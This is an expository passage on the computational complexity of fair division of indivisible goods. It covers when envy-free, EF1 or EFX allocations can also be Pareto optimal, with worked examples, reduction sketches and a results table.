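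Suppose there are three points on each side and all nine possible links, which gives eight agents and 18 goods. Carol can give Dan her three goods, worth 8 to her in total, and receive three worth 9 in total, while everyone else keeps the same value, so the allocation is not Pareto optimal (PO). If we delete any one link, the trades no longer form a closed ring, and the allocation is PO.

### Envy-free and Pareto optimal

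For identical agents, PO rules out nothing, so the problem is the same as for EF alone and is NP-complete even with two agents.

For two agents with different valuations, the problem is again equivalent to EF existence, and so NP-complete. Any Pareto improvement on an EF allocation leaves each agent with at least half of her total value, so the result is still EF. An EF allocation therefore proves that the answer is "yes", although it may not be PO itself and finding an improvement can be hard.

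With three agents, this argument fails because a trade between two of them can make the third envious:

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| agent 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| agent 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

If agent 1 gets a and b, agent 2 gets c and d, and agent 3 gets e, each agent values her own bundle at 3 and envies nobody. Agents 1 and 2 can then swap a for d, which raises both their values to 4. But agent 3 values a and c together at 4, so she now envies agent 2.

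No other allocation of these goods is both EF and PO. In a PO allocation, b and d go to agents 1 and 2, and e goes to agent 2 or 3.

- If agent 2 gets e, agent 3 needs both a and c to avoid envy. Agent 2 values those two goods at 4 and has at most 3.
- If agent 3 gets e and at least one of a and c, agent 2 needs a value of at least 3. She can reach it only with the other one of a and c and at least one of b and d, and agent 1 then envies her.
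- If agent 3 gets only e, agents 1 and 2 must each get one of a and c, and to avoid envying each other they must also get one each of b and d. They can then make the same kind of swap as before.

### An allocation that no allocation beats

An EF and PO allocation is an EF allocation that no other allocation improves on. Deciding whether one exists is a problem in the class Σ₂ᵖ. In such a problem, the answer is "yes" exactly when there is a short object to which no short objection exists, and a computer can test any given objection in polynomial time. Here the object is an EF allocation, and an objection is an allocation that makes some agent better off and none worse off.

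Σ₂ᵖ contains NP, coNP and Δ₂ᵖ, which contains the problem of deciding whether a maximin share allocation exists. The oracle algorithm for that problem computes every agent's share in advance, but there are no such targets for PO, because there can be many PO allocations with none better than another for everyone. Lim and colleagues conclude that a Σ₂ᵖ-hard problem probably can't be written as an integer linear programme of polynomial size, which is the form that general-purpose optimisation software solves.

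Bouveret and Lang (2008), in *Efficiency and Envy-freeness in Fair Division of Indivisible Goods*, first proved that deciding whether an EF and PO allocation exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The result is for agents who are either content with a bundle or not, and who describe the bundles that content them with a logical formula, such as "a, or both b and c". They also asked about additive valuations. De Keijzer proved that the problem is still Σ₂ᵖ-complete for these, in the 2008 preprint and in a 2009 paper with Bouveret, Tomas Klos and Yingqian Zhang. His proof needs a growing number of agents and a growing range of values.

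This left open whether the problem becomes easier if the number of agents is fixed or the values come from a fixed range. Bu and Tao showed in 2026 that neither restriction is enough by itself. The problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for six agents with values of any size, and also when the number of agents is unrestricted but every value is 0, 1 or 2.

### The proof for six agents

The proof for six agents starts from a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem with two lists of numbers and a target T. A player chooses some numbers from the first list, or none, and an opponent then tries to bring the sum to exactly T by adding numbers from the second list. The problem is to decide whether the player can make a choice that prevents the opponent from reaching T. If the first list contains only 3, the second contains 3 and 5, and T is 8, the opponent always succeeds. If the first list contains only 4 instead, the player wins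 by choosing it, because no numbers in the second list add up to the remaining 4.

The reduction turns every number into a pair of goods whose values differ by that number. The pairs have very different sizes, so that any bundle with the right total must contain one good from each pair. In an EF and PO allocation, the agents hold the following:

- Ann has one good from each first-list pair, which represents the player's choice.
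- Ben has the other good from each of those pairs and both goods from every second-list pair.
- Cara and Dora have identical valuations, so their bundles must be worth the same to them. Cara has a special good that she values at 1/3 less than Ben does.
- Two other agents have one good each. Ann and Ben value these goods too, and avoid envy only if they hold the bundles just described.

Ben could give Cara one good from each pair in exchange for the special good. Ben and Cara agree on the values of all the paired goods, which are whole numbers, so the trade harms neither only if the goods Ben gives are worth exactly what the special good is worth to him. The reduction sets that value so that the numbers these goods represent must add up to T. Ann's choice fixes which first-list goods Ben can offer, but he can pick either good from each second-list pair, so he can make such a trade exactly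 when the opponent can complete the sum.

Cara gains 1/3 from such a trade, so the original allocation is not Pareto optimal. Dora then envies Cara, so the new allocation is not envy-free. An allocation that is both envy-free and Pareto optimal exists exactly when the player has a winning choice. The proof doesn't determine the exact complexity for three, four or five agents, where the problem is NP-hard and in Σ₂ᵖ.

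### Using envy to set a limit

For the values 0, 1 and 2, Bu and Tao use a two-move version of the puzzle about networks in which every point has three links. The proof limits how much certain agents receive by adding other agents who would envy them if they received more.

Suppose we want to ensure that Alice gets a value of at most 5, and all the goods together are worth 12 to her. We add 13 agents who value those goods exactly as she does, and 65 new goods that only these 13 agents value, at 1 each. In a PO allocation, the 65 new goods all go to the 13 agents. In an EF allocation, these agents also have equal values, because they are identical. The original goods could add at most 12 to their combined value, which is too little to raise each agent's value by 1. Each therefore has a value of exactly 5 and would envy Alice if she had more.

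### Maximum welfare instead of Pareto optimality

If we require maximum welfare instead of PO, the problem stays in NP, because a computer can check both EF and maximum welfare in polynomial time. If each good has a single agent who values it most, only one allocation has maximum welfare, and we can test whether it is EF. The problem can be hard when goods are tied. With identical agents, every good is tied, and the problem is Partition again.

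The table gives Bu and Tao's results for additive valuations. "Bounded" values are whole numbers up to a constant of at least 2.

| agents | EF together with | 0/1 values | bounded values | values of any size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two | PO | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| two | maximum welfare | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| fixed number, six or more | PO | polynomial | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
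| fixed number, six or more | maximum welfare | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| any number | PO | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| any number | maximum welfare | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

For 0/1 values, an allocation is PO exactly when it maximizes welfare. The results for two agents depend on additivity, because without it an agent who receives half her total value may still prefer the other bundle. Bu and Tao prove that deciding whether an EF and PO allocation exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete even for two agents with general valuations.

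Weakening EF to envy-freeness up to one good (EF1) makes the maximum-welfare problem easy for two agents, but Aziz, Huang and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete for three or more. For envy-freeness up to any good (EFX), it is NP-complete even for two.

### EF1 and Pareto optimality always fit together

Ioannis Caragiannis, David Kurokawa and colleagues proved in 2016 that goods with additive valuations always have an allocation that is both EF1 and PO. Their proof uses an allocation that maximises Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the agents' values. Such an allocation is PO when every agent's value is positive, because any Pareto improvement would raise the mean.

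To see that it is EF1, suppose agent i envies agent j. Among the goods in j's bundle that i values, let g be the one with the lowest ratio of j's value to i's value. This ratio is no higher than the ratio for j's whole bundle:

vⱼ(g)/vᵢ(g) ≤ vⱼ(Aⱼ)/vᵢ(Aⱼ).

Moving g to agent i can't raise the product of the two agents' values, which means that

vᵢ(Aᵢ) + vᵢ(g) ≥ vⱼ(Aⱼ) · vᵢ(g)/vⱼ(g).

By the first inequality, the right-hand side is at least vᵢ(Aⱼ). Agent i therefore has no envy once g is removed.

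This proof doesn't give a fast algorithm, because maximising Nash welfare is NP-hard. According to the survey *Fair Division of Indivisible Items* (2025), the problem can be solved in polynomial time when every value is 0 or 1, but is NP-hard with three different values. It can also be solved in polynomial time when each agent values at most two goods, but is NP-hard when each may value three.

*Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations* (Barman, Krishnamurthy and Vaish, 2017) avoids the problem by pricing each good. Each agent i may hold only goods that give her the highest ratio of value to price, αᵢ. To her, her own bundle is therefore worth αᵢ times its price, and any other bundle is worth at most αᵢ times its price.

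The algorithm moves goods and adjusts prices until every agent's bundle costs at least as much as any other agent's bundle without its most expensive good. The allocation is EF1 because each agent's values are tied to the prices in this way. It is also fractionally Pareto optimal (fPO), so no allocation improves on it, even one that splits goods.

In the example with Alice and Bob's five goods, no allocation is both EF and fPO. But the allocation that gives Alice g1 and g3 and Bob the rest is EF1 and fPO. Alice values her goods at 140 and Bob's at 160, or 90 without g2.

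An allocation is also easier to check for fPO than for PO. Barman and colleagues note that checking whether an allocation is EF1 and PO is coNP-complete, while a linear programme can check fPO in polynomial time. Since an EF1 and fPO allocation always exists and is easy to verify, finding one can be NP-hard only if NP equals coNP, so a proof of NP-hardness is unlikely.

The algorithm runs in pseudo-polynomial time, which is fast when the values are small. For large values, it can find an allocation in polynomial time that meets both standards up to a factor of 1 + ε. Researchers have since found exact polynomial-time algorithms for several cases:

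- every value is one of two fixed numbers;
- there are at most three agents;
- there are only two agent types;
- the number of agents is fixed.

For a fixed number of agents, the algorithm in Mahara's *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Fair and Efficient Allocation* (2024) adds the agents one at a time and restores both EF1 and fPO after each addition. For an unlimited number of agents and values of any size, the best known result is still pseudo-polynomial time, according to *Fair Division with Strictly Increasing Valuations* (July 2026). Whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for this case is an open problem.

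### EFX and Pareto optimality can conflict

EFX and PO can conflict even with two agents and three goods. In an example by Plaut and Roughgarden, both agents value good a at 2, only agent 1 values b, and only agent 2 values c, each at 1. A PO allocation must give b to agent 1 and c to agent 2. Whoever also gets a then has a bundle that the other agent values at 2 even after b or c is removed from it, while she values her own bundle at only 1. An EFX allocation must therefore give one agent only a and the other both b and c, one of which is worthless to her. If both agents value a very highly, no PO allocation comes close to EFX.

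This example depends on the strict definition of EFX, which requires envy to disappear after the removal of any good, even one that the envious agent values at zero. If all values are positive, EFX and efficiency are always compatible for two agents and for any number of identical agents. They are also compatible when every value is one of two fixed positive numbers, because an allocation that maximises Nash welfare then satisfies both.

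Sepideh Mahabadi, Prasanna Ramakrishnan and Jakub Tarnawski show in *Pareto Inefficiency of EFX* that positive values aren't enough in general. Their instance has four agents and eight goods:

| | x | y | a | b | c | d | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent 1 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| agent 2 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| agent 3 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| agent 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

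In every EFX allocation, x and y are each the only good in a bundle. If one of them shared a bundle with another good, the remaining agents would need more value than the other goods can supply. Two agents therefore get x and y, and the other two divide the six smaller goods, some of which are worth more to the agents with x and y than to the agents who receive them.

For example, suppose agent 1 gets x, agent 2 gets y, agent 3 gets c, d and p, and agent 4 gets a, b and q. Their values are 7, 7, 8 and 6, and the allocation is EFX. If agent 2 instead gets b, c and q, agent 3 gets y and p, and agent 4 gets a and d, the values are 7, 8, 8 and 6, so agent 2 gains and nobody loses. But the new allocation is not EFX, because agent 4 values y alone at 7, more than her own bundle, and so still envies agent 3 after p is removed. A similar trade improves every other EFX allocation, which a computer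 can confirm by checking all 65,536 allocations.

Mahabadi and colleagues found the instance with AI agents that used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. There are about 10²⁷ tables with four agents, eight goods and whole-number values from 1 to 7, too many to try them all.

Relaxing EFX slightly doesn't remove the conflict with PO. An allocation is α-EFX if each agent values her own bundle at least α times as much as any other bundle after any one good is removed from it. For every α above 2/3, Mahabadi and colleagues construct an instance with four agents, nine goods and positive values in which no PO allocation is α-EFX. They leave open whether some smaller constant α is always compatible with PO when all values are positive.

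Deciding whether an allocation that is both EFX and PO exists is NP-hard if agents may value goods at zero. Lim and colleagues prove this even when there are at most three more goods than agents, a case in which EFX allocations always exist. Under the strict definition of EFX, the same problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.
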